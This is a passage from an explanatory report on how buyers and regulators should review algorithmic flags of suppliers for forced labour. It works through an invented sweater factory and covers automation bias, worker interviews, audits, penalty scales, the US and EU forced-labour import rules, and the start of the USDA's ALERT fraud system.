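| Violations depend on values | Survives | Survives for setting the standard and deciding unforeseen cases |
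| Someone must answer | Survives | Survives, but the person may answer for the system as a whole |
| A model repeats its errors | Becomes stronger if the agent shares the model's sources | Supports independent checks on a sample of cases |

The first argument still holds because some facts are not online. A supervisor's threats or a confiscated passport may leave no record until somebody talks to the workers. Software can do some of the questioning too. Eller and Duval describe &Wider, a Dutch company that surveys workers by automated phone call. Workers answer 20 simple questions anonymously by pressing a key. The anonymity protects them, and the phone format includes people who can't read. But workers can't raise problems the questions leave out, and investigators can't call them back for details.

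Having people collect facts for a better model to weigh works only if the facts are accurate. Dakar's officials collected facts for the first version of the algorithm, and their mistakes made it less accurate than the version that did not use their input.

The argument from values holds even if the model is excellent, because someone must decide what a correct judgement is before anyone can say that the model judges better. If people decide that recruitment fees are harmless, a very accurate model will not flag a factory for charging them.

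Agents increase the danger of repeated errors. If an agent reviews a flag by searching for the same news article that raised the score, it may confirm the accusation without adding evidence. An agent's instructions can also cause repeated errors. A manager might tell an agent to clear any flag where the supplier's registration number differs from the one in the news report. If a company re-registered under a new number, the agent would clear it every time. *Redrawing the AI Map* uses the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when such instructions have no owner, version history or test record. A buyer should approve and test an instruction to an agent as carefully as a change to the threshold.

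A strong case for an AI reviewer would need a comparison on supplier flags for which investigators had independently established the correct answers. The language models described earlier were tested this way on sanctions alerts, and the best of them removed nearly all the false ones. But those alerts could be settled with names and dates already in the file, which is true of few forced-labour cases.

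### When review makes decisions more accurate

Human review helps most when the reviewer has information that did not go into the score. The Allegheny screeners could listen to the caller and open the original records, so they could catch a wrong input in the software. A reviewer who sees only a vendor's dashboard cannot make these checks. Forming a preliminary view before seeing the score also helps, and Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. A buyer can test whether reviewers defer to the score by giving two similar groups the same file with different scores attached. If their findings differ, the difference comes from the score rather than the evidence.

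Reviewers also need enough time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on software. In the running example, a reviewer with 1,500 working hours a year could spend about an hour and a half on each of the 964 flags. That is enough to check a company's identity and read some news, but not to interview workers. If the reviewer reviewed only the 204 suppliers flagged by both the model and the hotline, they could spend more than seven hours on each.

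Reviewers need real authority to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that they know they may override it, and that doing so should not harm their careers when managers measure how many cases they process. Even small obstacles to overriding a flag matter. In Allegheny, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case but not to investigate it. That makes sense when investigating means a visit and closing the case may leave a child in danger. If a supplier loses a contract when a flag is confirmed, the buyer should instead require the extra approval for confirming the flag, so that clearing an innocent supplier is easier.

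Finally, reviewers need to know how the model has failed before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases the system is known to have got wrong. Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. The Allegheny screeners had learned to assess cases before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. But experience isn't enough either. Knebelmann and colleagues found that more training or practice would not have helped the Dakar officials much. The city had no systematic record of property prices, so the officials had little chance to discover their mistakes. A supplier reviewer who never hears what a later inspection found has the same problem.

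Where reviewers can't meet these conditions, they may do better with a narrower job. Dakar's officials were still less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, so Knebelmann and colleagues suggest using officials for the lowest-value fifth and the algorithm for the rest. A buyer could likewise use fixed checks for mistaken identity and assign its reviewers to the small workshops that the model has almost no data on, provided the reviewers have better information about them than the model has.

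## Reviewing a flagged supplier step by step

A review should start with the quickest and cheapest checks, so that a case of mistaken identity takes ten minutes to clear and only the hardest cases need a site visit. The example below follows an invented sweater factory through every step. A clothing brand's model for detecting unauthorised subcontracting has flagged the factory because the brand now pays it 16% less per sweater than last year and the factory's orders equal 130% of its capacity.

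A low price and a nearly full factory are both real warning signs, but *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) finds that a nearly full factory matters more in the clothing orders described earlier. A 25% price cut added only about 3 percentage points to the chance of subcontracting.

### Confirm who the supplier is

The reviewer compares the flagged record with the buyer's file and looks for two matching identifiers, such as a registration number and an address. If the identifiers conflict, the reviewer clears the supplier and corrects the record. If only the name matches, the reviewer gives no weight to anything else in the file until they find a second match.

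Companies that have changed their name need the most care. Qi, Guo and Li (2026), in *Benefit-Targeted Routing and Bounded Revision for LLM-Based Evidence Screening*, used language models to judge from web pages whether a firm makes a given product in a given US state. They were looking for suppliers rather than flagging suspicious ones, but they also had to decide which records belonged to the same company. Human reviewers audited a sample of the provisional merges and confirmed all 50 where the names were the same, 22 of the 28 where the records came from different web domains, and only 15 of the 22 where the name had changed.

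The sweater factory's registration number and address both match, so the review continues.

### Read the evidence before the score

The reviewer reads the evidence with the score hidden, writes a provisional view in a sentence or two, and only then looks at the score. This order limits automation bias. Qi and colleagues similarly had their annotators start without seeing the models' answers or each other's.

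Even with the score hidden, the reviewer knows that every supplier in the queue scored above the threshold. A manager can mix in unflagged suppliers, perhaps one file in ten, which adds about 11% to the number of files. The manager can also shuffle each week's files so that their order doesn't reveal the ranking.

If the reviewer's provisional view differs from the score, the reviewer looks for the input that explains the difference, which may be a wrong number or a fact they overlooked. The reviewer can then change their mind, but needs to write down a reason other than the score.

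For the sweater factory, the reviewer writes, "Can't tell. Is the capacity figure current?" The score turns out to be 0.71, above the threshold of 0.5, but this doesn't show whether the capacity figure is current.

### Check dates and sources

For each fact in the file, the reviewer notes when the event happened, who first reported it and how they knew. Copies of one article count as one source. The reviewer checks internal data the same way, because a certificate or a capacity figure can be years old.

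Reviewers should also check quotations against the original source, especially if software extracted them. Qi and colleagues had a language model recheck the quotations behind 71 provisional "yes" answers, and it changed 31 of those answers to "unclear". In three of the changed cases both human annotators had answered "yes", so the model may have been too strict, although the annotators could consult extra sources. Even when a quotation is exact, the reviewer still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

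The brand's capacity figure for the sweater factory, 50,000 sweaters a month, comes from an audit 26 months ago. The factory now has orders for 65,000 a month, so the "130%" is today's orders divided by an old capacity figure.

### List the innocent explanations

Before contacting anyone, the reviewer lists the suspected violation along with ways an honest supplier could have produced the same evidence. Each explanation needs a fact that the reviewer can check. Otherwise the reviewer could easily collect only evidence that fits the accusation.

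| Possible explanation | What the reviewer would expect to find | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The factory sends work to an unapproved workshop | It ships more than its machines can knit, or unfinished sweaters leave the site | Machine counters, gate records, workers |
| The factory has expanded | New machines and more staff since the audit | Invoices, import records, payroll |
| Delivery dates are further apart than the model assumes | Fewer sweaters due each month | The brand's order system |
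| An approved subcontractor does part of the work | A name on the brand's approved list | The brand's own records |
| Yarn has become cheaper | Other knitwear suppliers have cut their prices too | The brand's other quotations |

The reviewer can explain the lower price without leaving the office. Yarn has fallen from $6 to $4 a kilogram, and each sweater takes 400 grams, so the supplier saves 80 cents a sweater. It cut its price by the same amount, from $5.00 to $4.20, and the brand's other knitwear suppliers made similar cuts. But the delivery dates and the approved list don't explain the full order book.

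Caro and colleagues found more unauthorised subcontracting than average at factories that made over four categories of product, and a supplier who claims to be able to produce anything deserves a closer look. Industry insiders also told them about "mock factories", which pass the buyer's audit but make nothing and transfer every order elsewhere. The sweater factory makes only sweaters, which counts slightly in its favour, but the reviewer has not yet ruled out that it is a mock factory.

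### Ask the supplier

Asking the supplier for an explanation takes little effort and often settles the matter, but it also alerts management. That does little harm when the question is about capacity. If workers may be under threat, managers could hide evidence or look for whoever complained, so the reviewer should hear from workers or visit the site first.

The request should explain the concern well enough for the supplier to answer it, without revealing anything that only one worker could have reported. It should ask for existing records from particular dates and set a deadline, and thirty days is reasonable. The International Cocoa Initiative's *Guidelines on the application of the EU Regulation* (2026), a briefing on the coming European ban on products of forced labour, describes a 30-day period in which companies can show the authorities that they are dealing with a problem.

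The supplier's documents need to be checked against outside sources. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, who described factories that keep two sets of books and consultants who prepare false records for them. A reviewer can compare a payroll with electricity bills, or an invoice with the seller's own records. A supplier's failure to reply doesn't prove a violation, but the reviewer then has to get the missing information another way.

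The sweater factory replies in nine days that it added 40 knitting machines to its 100 last spring and that its workforce grew from 400 to 520. The machine manufacturer confirms the sale. Each machine knits 20 sweaters a day for 25 days a month, so the factory can now make 140 × 20 × 25 = 70,000 sweaters a month. Orders for 65,000 use 93% of that capacity.

### Hear from workers without exposing them

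Workers may know things that no document shows, but they may lose their jobs for saying them. ELA and FRA's *Detecting and addressing labour exploitation* (2025), a guide for labour inspectors by two European Union agencies, advises against speaking to workers in front of the employer. It also advises against using the employer or colleagues as interpreters, because they could be involved in the exploitation.

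Interviewers should begin by asking the worker to describe a typical day, then ask about hours, wages, debts and whether anyone took the worker's passport. ELA and FRA warn against questions such as "Why did you not leave?", which sound like blame. Gaps and a confused order of events are normal in such accounts, so interviewers shouldn't treat them as signs of lying. They should give the worker a contact number and, if the worker wants it, a referral to a support service.

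The interviews should take place away from the factory. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that managers often coach workers before a visit. When told that nobody worked overtime, one auditor would ask whether the workers had been to the pagoda on Sunday. In a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10% reported that their audits included off-site interviews. The buyer should speak to enough people that managers can't guess who said what, and keep names out of any file that its purchasing staff can open.

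Where even a private interview feels dangerous, a survey can give workers plausible deniability. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) describes a telephone experiment with 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing company. In a method called hard garbling, the software keeps every "yes" but changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes", so a worker can always deny having complained. According to Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, garbling raised reports of threatening behaviour by 45%, sexual harassment by 271% and physical harassment by 290% compared with direct questions.

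The researchers can still calculate the true rate of complaints. If the software changes a share q of the "no" answers, and a share y of all recorded answers are "yes", the true share t is

t = (y − q) / (1 − q).

Suppose q is 20% and 28 of 100 recorded answers are "yes". Then t is 10%, so only 10 of the 28 recorded complaints are genuine, and nobody knows which. A buyer can use such data to learn that a factory has a problem. The data also justify a mild step against a particular supervisor, such as training or a closer review, but VoxDev notes that dismissal would need further investigation.

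In the same survey, only 8% of production teams with at least one report of sexual harassment had a second report, so a reviewer who waits for two workers to report the same thing may miss most cases.

The sweater factory's flag doesn't suggest coercion, so the brand uses a lighter method. It adds two questions to a telephone survey it already runs at six factories, which hides that one of them is under review. The 35 workers it reaches at the sweater factory mention the new machines, and none has seen unfinished sweaters leave the site.

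### Decide whether to visit, and whether to announce it

A visit is worth its cost when the reviewer can answer the remaining question only on site. For the sweater factory, that question is whether the 140 machines are there and running. If the earlier steps had already answered it, the reviewer could stop.

Evidence from food inspection suggests that unannounced visits find more problems than announced ones. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) compared 2,929 announced and 828 unannounced routine inspections of Finnish meat, fish and dairy plants. Inspectors found problems that impaired food safety or misled consumers in 6.7% of announced visits and 16.4% of unannounced ones.

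The inspectors did not choose plants for unannounced visits at random, so they may have picked the ones they distrusted. But the gap was widest for faults that staff can fix quickly. For hygiene in storage areas, failing grades were about nine times as common in unannounced visits as in announced ones, and for work clothes about eight times. They were three times as common for building upkeep and about twice as common for sampling and testing. This suggests that at least some plants cleaned up for announced visits.

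A randomised trial found no such effect in hospitals. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen, 2017) compared the two kinds of accreditation visit across Denmark, and hospitals did equally well on performance indicators either way. The Finnish evidence is probably closer to supplier review, because accreditation tests whether a hospital follows good practice, and hospitals may have less reason than factories to hide anything.

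Giving a supplier notice of a visit also has practical advantages. The visitor may need a visa and an interpreter, and must know the site will be open. According to Pharmaceutical Online (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration gave advance notice of nearly 90% of its foreign drug-plant inspections in fiscal year 2023 for such reasons. The agency has since said it will make more unannounced visits abroad.

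An hour's notice can be a good compromise. Kosola and colleagues cite a study in which a day's notice changed inspection grades, while an hour was too short to correct faults but long enough for managers to prepare. A buyer should come unannounced, or with little notice, when the supplier could remove the evidence overnight, as with underage workers or locked exits. Longer notice does less harm when the visitor mainly needs to meet a particular manager or see bulky records that outside sources can verify.

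At the sweater factory, the reviewer gives an hour's notice so that the production manager will be there. The reviewer counts 140 machines, nearly all of them running. Their counters show that they knitted enough panels for about 195,000 sweaters over the past three months, which matches what the factory shipped. The gate records show no unfinished goods going out.

### What a one-day audit can miss

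An auditor can count machines or find a blocked exit in a day, but can rarely discover coercion or harassment in that time. When the auditing firm ELEVATE surveyed workers in Bangladesh, 30% said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. In its audits over the same period, the rate of reported inhumane treatment, which includes sexual harassment, was 0.18%. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio means little, but the audits clearly missed a widespread problem.

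Human Rights Watch gives several reasons why audits can fail to confirm labour abuses. An auditor in Indonesia heard that managers ended the contracts of pregnant workers, but couldn't confirm it because the women had already left. A supplier in Thailand used 21 labour brokers, far too many for one or two people to investigate in a day. By contrast, a 100-staff-day investigation of an Asian manufacturer found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers.

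The audit report can also leave out problems the auditor found. An auditor in Myanmar submitted more than 20 findings and got the report back with nine, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. A reviewer who relies on an old audit should ask who paid for it, whether the auditors interviewed anyone off-site, and whether the original notes still exist.

A clean one-day audit can't by itself clear a supplier of forced labour or harassment. Where a government imposes the forced labour, even a long visit may be useless, because workers can't safely speak to any visitor. The reviewer then has to rely on evidence from outside the factory, such as records showing that the supplier took part in a state labour programme.

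### Record one of three findings

The reviewer ends with one of three findings:

- Confirmed means that evidence other than the score establishes the violation.
- Cleared means that the reviewer has explained the reasons for the flag, looked where the violation would have left traces, and found none.
- Unresolved means that the evidence supports neither conclusion.

Each finding should name the suspected violation and the dates it covers, because a factory cleared of subcontracting in spring may still owe its workers wages. It should also list the main evidence, the explanations the reviewer rejected and why, and anything that would justify reopening the case. The reviewer should record severity in a separate field, because breaking a buyer's rule does not necessarily harm anyone. For example, Caro and colleagues heard of an advanced Chinese factory that was missing from the approved list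 only because certification was too burdensome, and sending work there would still break the buyer's rule.

Reviewers need the third finding because they often disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Qi and colleagues asked two annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" for 300 cases. The annotators agreed on 244, or 81%. Their kappa was 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In all 56 disagreements, one annotator answered "unclear" and the other "yes" or "no". In another 300 cases, where both annotators could use only the same saved text, they agreed on 240.

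The firms in that study were advertising what they made. A supplier with something to hide leaves more misleading evidence, so reviewers of flags may also disagree about "confirmed" and "cleared". But the result suggests that an organisation can improve consistency by writing down how much evidence each finding needs. It can also split the decision into smaller questions, such as whether the identity is right and whether the event happened. The study's annotators agreed on 86% to 92% of cases for each component, compared with 81% for the overall answer.

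Without an "unresolved" category, reviewers have to either clear or confirm doubtful cases. Suppose 150 of the running example's 964 flags are doubtful, and 45 of those suppliers are in violation. If reviewers clear them all, 45 violators get a clean record, and if they confirm them all, 105 innocent suppliers get a finding against them. Either way, the model may later learn from those decisions as if they were facts.

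Reviewers can also use "unresolved" to set difficult files aside. For each unresolved file, they should record which fact is missing, who will look for it and by when. If nobody can get it, the finding stays unresolved, and the buyer should not treat the supplier as partly guilty.

The finding on the sweater factory reads: "The factory is cleared of unauthorised subcontracting for January to June. The price fell with the cost of yarn. Our capacity figure was out of date. The site knitted everything it shipped. We will reopen the case if orders exceed 70,000 a month or a worker reports unfinished goods leaving." The reviewer also corrects the capacity figure in the brand's database.

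### Have a second person check serious cases

A second person should review any finding that could end a supplier's contract, and any decision to clear a supplier of forced labour or violence. This person should read the evidence before the first reviewer's conclusion, and should not work for the team that places the orders. The formal appeal, which the supplier starts, is a separate safeguard.

If the two reviewers disagree, they should go back to the evidence, because the later opinion isn't automatically better. Qi and colleagues replaced one language model's answer with a second model's wherever the second model had given one. This brought 33 of the 300 cases into agreement with the first annotator, but it also made 16 cases that had agreed disagree.

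A third opinion should cover only the points in dispute. In the same project, a model that resolved disagreements between two earlier passes could also alter answers they had agreed on, and it changed 321 of 2,145 of these from "no" to "unclear". Restricting it to the disputed fields prevented this, though it made no clear difference to how often the results matched the human annotators. The restriction also lets everyone see which points changed and why, a protection that the auditor in Myanmar didn't have.

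The sweater factory isn't a serious case, but the brand also rechecks one in ten of its cleared files, and this one is selected. The second reviewer asks whether the gate records include the night shift. They do, so the reviewer upholds the finding.

A manager can often tell from the closed files which step is failing.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Identity | Suppliers keep proving that the record belongs to another firm |
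| Evidence before score | Provisional views almost always match the score, or carry a later time stamp than the moment the reviewer opened it |
| Dates and sources | Files contain many links but no date for the event |
| Innocent explanations | The same one or two explanations appear in every file |
| Supplier's answer | Most clearances rest on the supplier's own documents |
| Workers' accounts | Every worker gives the same answer, or somebody loses their job after an interview |
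| Visit | Visitors report blocked exits but never problems with wages or threats |
| Finding | Almost no cases are unresolved, or unresolved cases have no next date |
| Second check | The second reviewer never disagrees, or changes findings without a reason |

### How much work 964 flags create

Desk checks on all 964 flagged suppliers, at two hours each, would take 1,928 hours, or 257 working days of seven and a half hours. Visits to all of them, at two days each, would take another 1,928 days. A reviewer who works 1,500 hours a year has 200 working days, so completing all the checks and visits in a year would take about 11 full-time reviewers.

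Staged review cuts this by more than half. In the table, desk checks clear 70% of the innocent suppliers, and enquiries to suppliers and workers clear half of the rest. Each stage also wrongly clears a few violators. These rates are invented, so a buyer would have to measure its own.

| Stage | Suppliers | In violation | Time for each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | 964 | 180 | 2 hours | 257 |
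| Supplier and workers | 397 | 162 | Half a day | 199 |
| Visit | 270 | 153 | 2 days | 540 |

The total is 996 days, enough work for five full-time reviewers. More than half of the visits now go to suppliers in violation, compared with 19% if the buyer visited everyone. However, 27 of the 180 violators never get a visit. Whether that is acceptable depends on the violation. For suspected forced labour, a buyer might skip the middle stage and visit every supplier that the desk check can't clear.

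The order of the checks within a stage also affects how long the review takes. If 145 of the flags are cases of mistaken identity, closing each one after ten minutes instead of two hours saves about 266 hours, or 35 working days.

A team of two has only 400 days. Desk checks on every flag would leave 143 days, enough to take about 57 cases through enquiries and a visit. The team would have to choose those cases by likelihood and severity and record the others as unresolved, because lack of time is not a valid reason to clear them.

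### How false alarms wear down attention

At a precision of 19%, reviewers open about four false flags for every real one. They may come to expect each new flag to be false and stop looking carefully. Researchers have measured this problem, known as alert fatigue, in medicine, where prescribing software constantly warns doctors about possible mistakes.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, their clinics' software gave them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that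 repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

The number of patients or visits made no difference, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over time, so the problem was the number of alerts per visit and how many were repeats, not a heavy workload or boredom with an old alert. Still, the study was observational, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision. Doctors also receive alerts while treating a patient, whereas a supplier reviewer's main job is to examine flags, so the effect may differ in size for supplier reviewers.

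Other medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, cites a study of British nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts a shift were, by their own account, less vigilant than those who received fewer than 10, and they overrode more alerts. The review also discusses sorting alerts into tiers by severity, which has proved feasible at single sites.

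Repeat flags are the easiest place for supplier teams to start. All the flags on one supplier should go into one file, and a flag based on evidence that a reviewer has already explained should not return to the queue. If nobody had corrected the sweater factory's capacity figure, the same full order book could have triggered a new flag every month. But the buyer should mute only the explained evidence, not the supplier, so that a later complaint from a worker still opens a review.

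## Penalties, the law and the supplier's right to answer

A reviewer's finding records what happened at a supplier. The decision to hold the goods, end the contract or name the supplier in public is separate, and it causes most of the harm from a false positive. Customs services and regulators make such decisions too, and their rules differ on who loses when neither side can prove its case.

### What a wrong penalty costs

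Suppose the brand in the last example bought half of the 65,000 sweaters the factory makes each month and had cancelled its orders as soon as the model raised the flag. Each sweater sells for $4.20 and contains $1.60 of yarn, so the factory would have lost about $84,500 a month after saving on yarn. If its 520 workers earn an average of $150 a month, that loss is more than its $78,000 payroll, and the factory would soon have had to lay people off because of a capacity figure that was 26 months old.

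A held shipment usually costs less. The importer pays for storage and may miss the selling season, but it can pass the loss on to the factory by refusing to pay or demanding a discount.

A public listing is the hardest penalty to undo. Other buyers and banks copy the supplier's name into their own systems, and a later correction may never reach them. Vendors that sell the same risk score to several buyers cause a similar problem without any publicity. If six buyers subscribe to the same score, a supplier can lose six contracts because of one wrong record.

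Workers lose wages in each case. A migrant worker who borrowed money to pay a recruiter still owes it after a layoff, and may have to accept a worse job to repay it.

### A scale of responses

The cost rule gave thresholds of 2% for a desk check and 80% for ending a contract. A buyer also needs to specify what kind of evidence each step requires. The scale below is one reasonable way to do this.

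| Response | Proof needed | Supplier's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Question or request for records | A flag | Enough detail and time to answer |
| Site visit | A flag that the desk check could not explain | A copy of what the visitor recorded, without workers' names |
| Pause on new orders | Specific evidence of serious, continuing harm, from a source other than the score | An end date, and payment for finished work |
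| Repair plan | A confirmed finding | A say in the timetable and in who pays |
| Fewer orders or a financial penalty | A confirmed finding, plus concealment or a broken repair plan | An appeal before the penalty starts |
| Ending the contract | A confirmed serious violation, checked by a second person, that the supplier cannot or will not repair | An appeal first, then notice and payment of what the buyer owes |
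| Public listing | The same, with evidence the buyer could defend in court | A chance to correct the draft |

An unresolved finding can justify another question or a visit, but never a penalty.

The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's forced labour ban also call for companies to use their influence over a supplier first and to end the relationship only as a last resort, according to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026). But when a government imposes the forced labour, leaving may be the only workable option, because a factory owner can repay recruitment fees or return passports but can't easily refuse to take part in a state programme.

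### Acting before there is proof

On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed. Factory managers ordered their workers back the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Nobody had proved that the building would fall, but closing the factories for a few days would have been right even if the cracks had turned out harmless.

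A buyer can act this early if the action protects workers without punishing the supplier. It can call the fire service, pay for workers to stay at home while an engineer inspects the building, or insist that the supplier open a locked exit the same day. Two weeks' wages for the sweater factory's 520 workers would cost about $36,000. That is a very small sum for protecting them from a real danger, and the supplier would lose little from a false alarm.

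Coercion is harder to deal with because a sudden pause in orders can alert the people responsible, who may then move or threaten the workers. The buyer should first ask a trusted workers' organisation or a competent authority how to reach the workers safely.

An emergency measure against an innocent supplier can become permanent because nobody reviews the file again. The buyer should set a time limit at the start, perhaps 14 days, and require someone outside the original team to approve any extension. If the suspicion was wrong, the buyer should compensate the supplier for the interruption.

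### The American presumption

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) puts the burden of proof on the importer. US Customs and Border Protection must presume that goods were made with forced labour if any part of them comes from Xinjiang, in western China, or from a company on the public UFLPA Entity List. The importer can rebut the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

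*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedures in the agency's June 2026 guidance. The last two rows of the table concern an older law, which covers forced labour anywhere in the world.

| Customs action | What customs needs | What the importer can do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFLPA, suspected link | Suspicion of a link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Show that there is no link, or rebut the presumption | 30 days |
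| UFLPA, established link | A determination that the link exists | Export or destroy the goods, or protest with evidence | 180 days |
| Withhold Release Order | Reasonable suspicion of forced labour | Export or destroy the goods, or show that the order does not cover them or that no forced labour was involved | Three months |
| Formal customs "Finding" | Probable cause, a stronger basis than suspicion | Petition against seizure | 30 days |

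An importer with a suspected link can dispute it, for example by arguing that the cotton came from Brazil. If the importer instead argues that the Xinjiang workers who picked the cotton worked voluntarily, it concedes the link and has to meet the higher standard of proof. A gap in one supplier's records can then undermine the whole submission.

From October 2024 to April 2026, customs detained 17,651 shipments under the act and denied entry to 10,959 of them, or 62%, as McAllister and colleagues report. The rest may have been released or still be awaiting a decision. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that roughly 7,325 shipments were stopped in the year to September 2025 and about 6.5% of them were released. The two counts probably use different units. In June 2026 the agency revised its statistics to count each import transaction as a shipment, according to Sourcemap's *CBP Revamps Forced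 Labor Dashboard for 2026, Signaling Increased Focus on Enforcement* (2026).

The agency's figures combine two kinds of release, so the 6.5% is not the share of false positives. In the first kind, the importer showed that the goods had no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, so the suspicion was wrong. In the second, the link was real but the importer proved that nobody had worked under coercion. A guilty importer with convincing papers can also obtain a release.

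Denials are just as ambiguous, because some innocent importers presumably give up. The detained shipments in the longer count were worth about $16,700 each on average, and an importer may well spend more than that on tracing, translating and indexing records.

Release rates have also changed far too much to measure how accurate the targeting is. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* reports that by May 2023 customs had stopped 4,269 shipments, of which it had released 1,608 and denied 679. About 70% of the decided cases had ended in release. That share has since fallen, and the kinds of goods stopped, the quality of importers' records and the agency's strictness could all have contributed.

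Enforcement has been uneven. Customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*. JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement* reports that the value of stopped goods fell from $1.40 billion in 2024 to roughly $183 million in 2025, although the number of shipments rose.

The presumption applies to everything a company on the Entity List makes. Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) reports that the government added 43 companies in mid-2026, the largest expansion so far. Three genomics companies followed on 29 October, according to Newsroom America. *US DHS gains access to Pamir forced labour intelligence tool* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the office that runs the list gained access to a commercial intelligence platform in October. If officials use such a platform to find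 candidates, they need to trace its claims to the original evidence, because a mistaken listing would affect all of the company's American customers at once.

A listed company can ask for removal or go to court, but it can stay listed in the meantime. Ninestar, a Chinese printer maker listed in June 2023, asked the US Court of International Trade to suspend its listing during the case, but the court refused in February 2024.

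### The European investigation

The EU's Forced Labour Regulation (2024/3015) puts the burden on the authority. It bans products made with forced labour from the EU market, wherever they come from, and will apply from 14 December 2027. The European Commission will investigate suspected forced labour outside the EU, and national authorities will investigate cases in their own countries. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out these stages:

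1. In the preliminary phase, the authority asks the company what it has done about forced labour risks. The company has 30 working days to answer.
2. Within another 30 working days, the authority decides whether there is a "substantiated concern", meaning a reasonable indication, based on verifiable facts, that forced labour is likely. If there isn't, or the company has removed the reasons for concern, the case ends.
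3. Otherwise the authority opens an investigation and tells the company within three working days. It gives its reasons unless they would jeopardise the outcome. The company has between 30 and 60 working days to supply information and can ask for longer.
4. The authority aims to decide within nine months. If it cannot establish a violation, it must close the case.
5. If it does establish one, it bans the product and orders the company to withdraw and dispose of it. The company normally has at least 30 working days to comply, or 10 for perishable goods.

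The authority must respect the company's right to be heard throughout. It can skip the first request for information if asking would help the company hide the abuse.

A company can ask for a review at any time if it has substantial new information, and the authority must answer within 30 working days. It can also challenge a national authority's decision in court, and a Commission decision in the EU courts. The review procedure suits a company that has ended forced labour better than one that never used forced labour. An innocent company may have no new evidence and object only to how the authority read the old evidence, so it may have to go to court.

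Fines apply only to companies that defy a decision, for example by continuing to sell a banned product. Covington's *European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines* (2026) explains that the authority needs "credible evidence" of forced labour but may combine several kinds, including circumstantial evidence. A company that is already fixing the problem can get time to finish before a full investigation begins.

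The burden of proof determines which errors occur when records can't settle a case. Suppose customs stops 200 shipments, half of them made with forced labour, and the available records settle 60% of the cases correctly, leaving 40 shipments of each kind unresolved. If the importer bears the burden, customs turns away the 40 innocent shipments. If the authority bears it, the 40 shipments made with forced labour enter the market. Changing the burden only exchanges one error for the other, and better records are the only way to reduce both.

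The American presumption is easiest to defend in Xinjiang, where workers can't speak freely and the government controls access. If investigators could prove guilt for only one guilty shipment in ten, an authority with the burden of proof would let 90 of the 100 guilty shipments through. The EU regulation partly deals with this through an exception that lets the authority decide on whatever other facts it has when a company or government refuses information without good reason, misleads the authority or obstructs it. The authority may need this exception often, because it can inspect a site outside the EU only if the companies consent and the country's government does not object.

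Neither system gives the factory much chance to answer. In the US, the importer defends the shipment, and in the EU, businesses that sell in the EU or export from it have the right to be heard. A foreign factory that sells to an importer depends on that importer to defend it, and the importer may prefer to switch suppliers. The EU regulation discourages this a little, because switching suppliers does not count as eliminating forced labour and so does not lift a ban.

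Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs. Documentary Compliance* predicts that the American emphasis on documents will spread to other countries' import bans, because customs officers can check papers quickly and consistently. That would favour suppliers with good records over suppliers with good conditions. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Joint CSO union letter on EU FLR guidance and portal*, unions and campaign groups warn against relying on companies' own audits to show that there is no forced labour, and ask the authorities to cross-check what companies submit.

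The EU is also building a public database of forced labour risks. The European Commission's *Which products and areas are at risk of forced labour?* describes it as indicative and only one of the sources an authority may use. The database covers products and places, and the regulation forbids publicly naming companies in it. A buyer who uses it in a supplier's score should treat it as a country or industry feature, with the false positives that such features cause. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026) reports that the database was due on 14 June 2026 but was still missing in July. The public channel for reporting suspected cases opens on 14 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Who to contact*.

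### Food shops and the ALERT system

American food shops can lose an important part of their income because of patterns in payment data. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income households a card for buying food. Some shops engage in "trafficking", which usually means swapping benefits for cash. A shop might charge $100 to a customer's card, hand over $50 in cash and keep the difference.

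The US Department of Agriculture looks for trafficking with software called ALERT (Anti-fraud Locator using EBT Retailer Transactions; EBT is the electronic system behind the cards). It searches for patterns such as several purchases on one card within a short time, unusually large purchases for the type of shop, cards emptied in one or two visits, and many totals ending in the same number of cents. A case then proceeds as follows:

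1. An analyst examines the transactions and compares them with those of similar shops nearby. The department usually also has someone visit the shop to record its stock, prices and checkouts.
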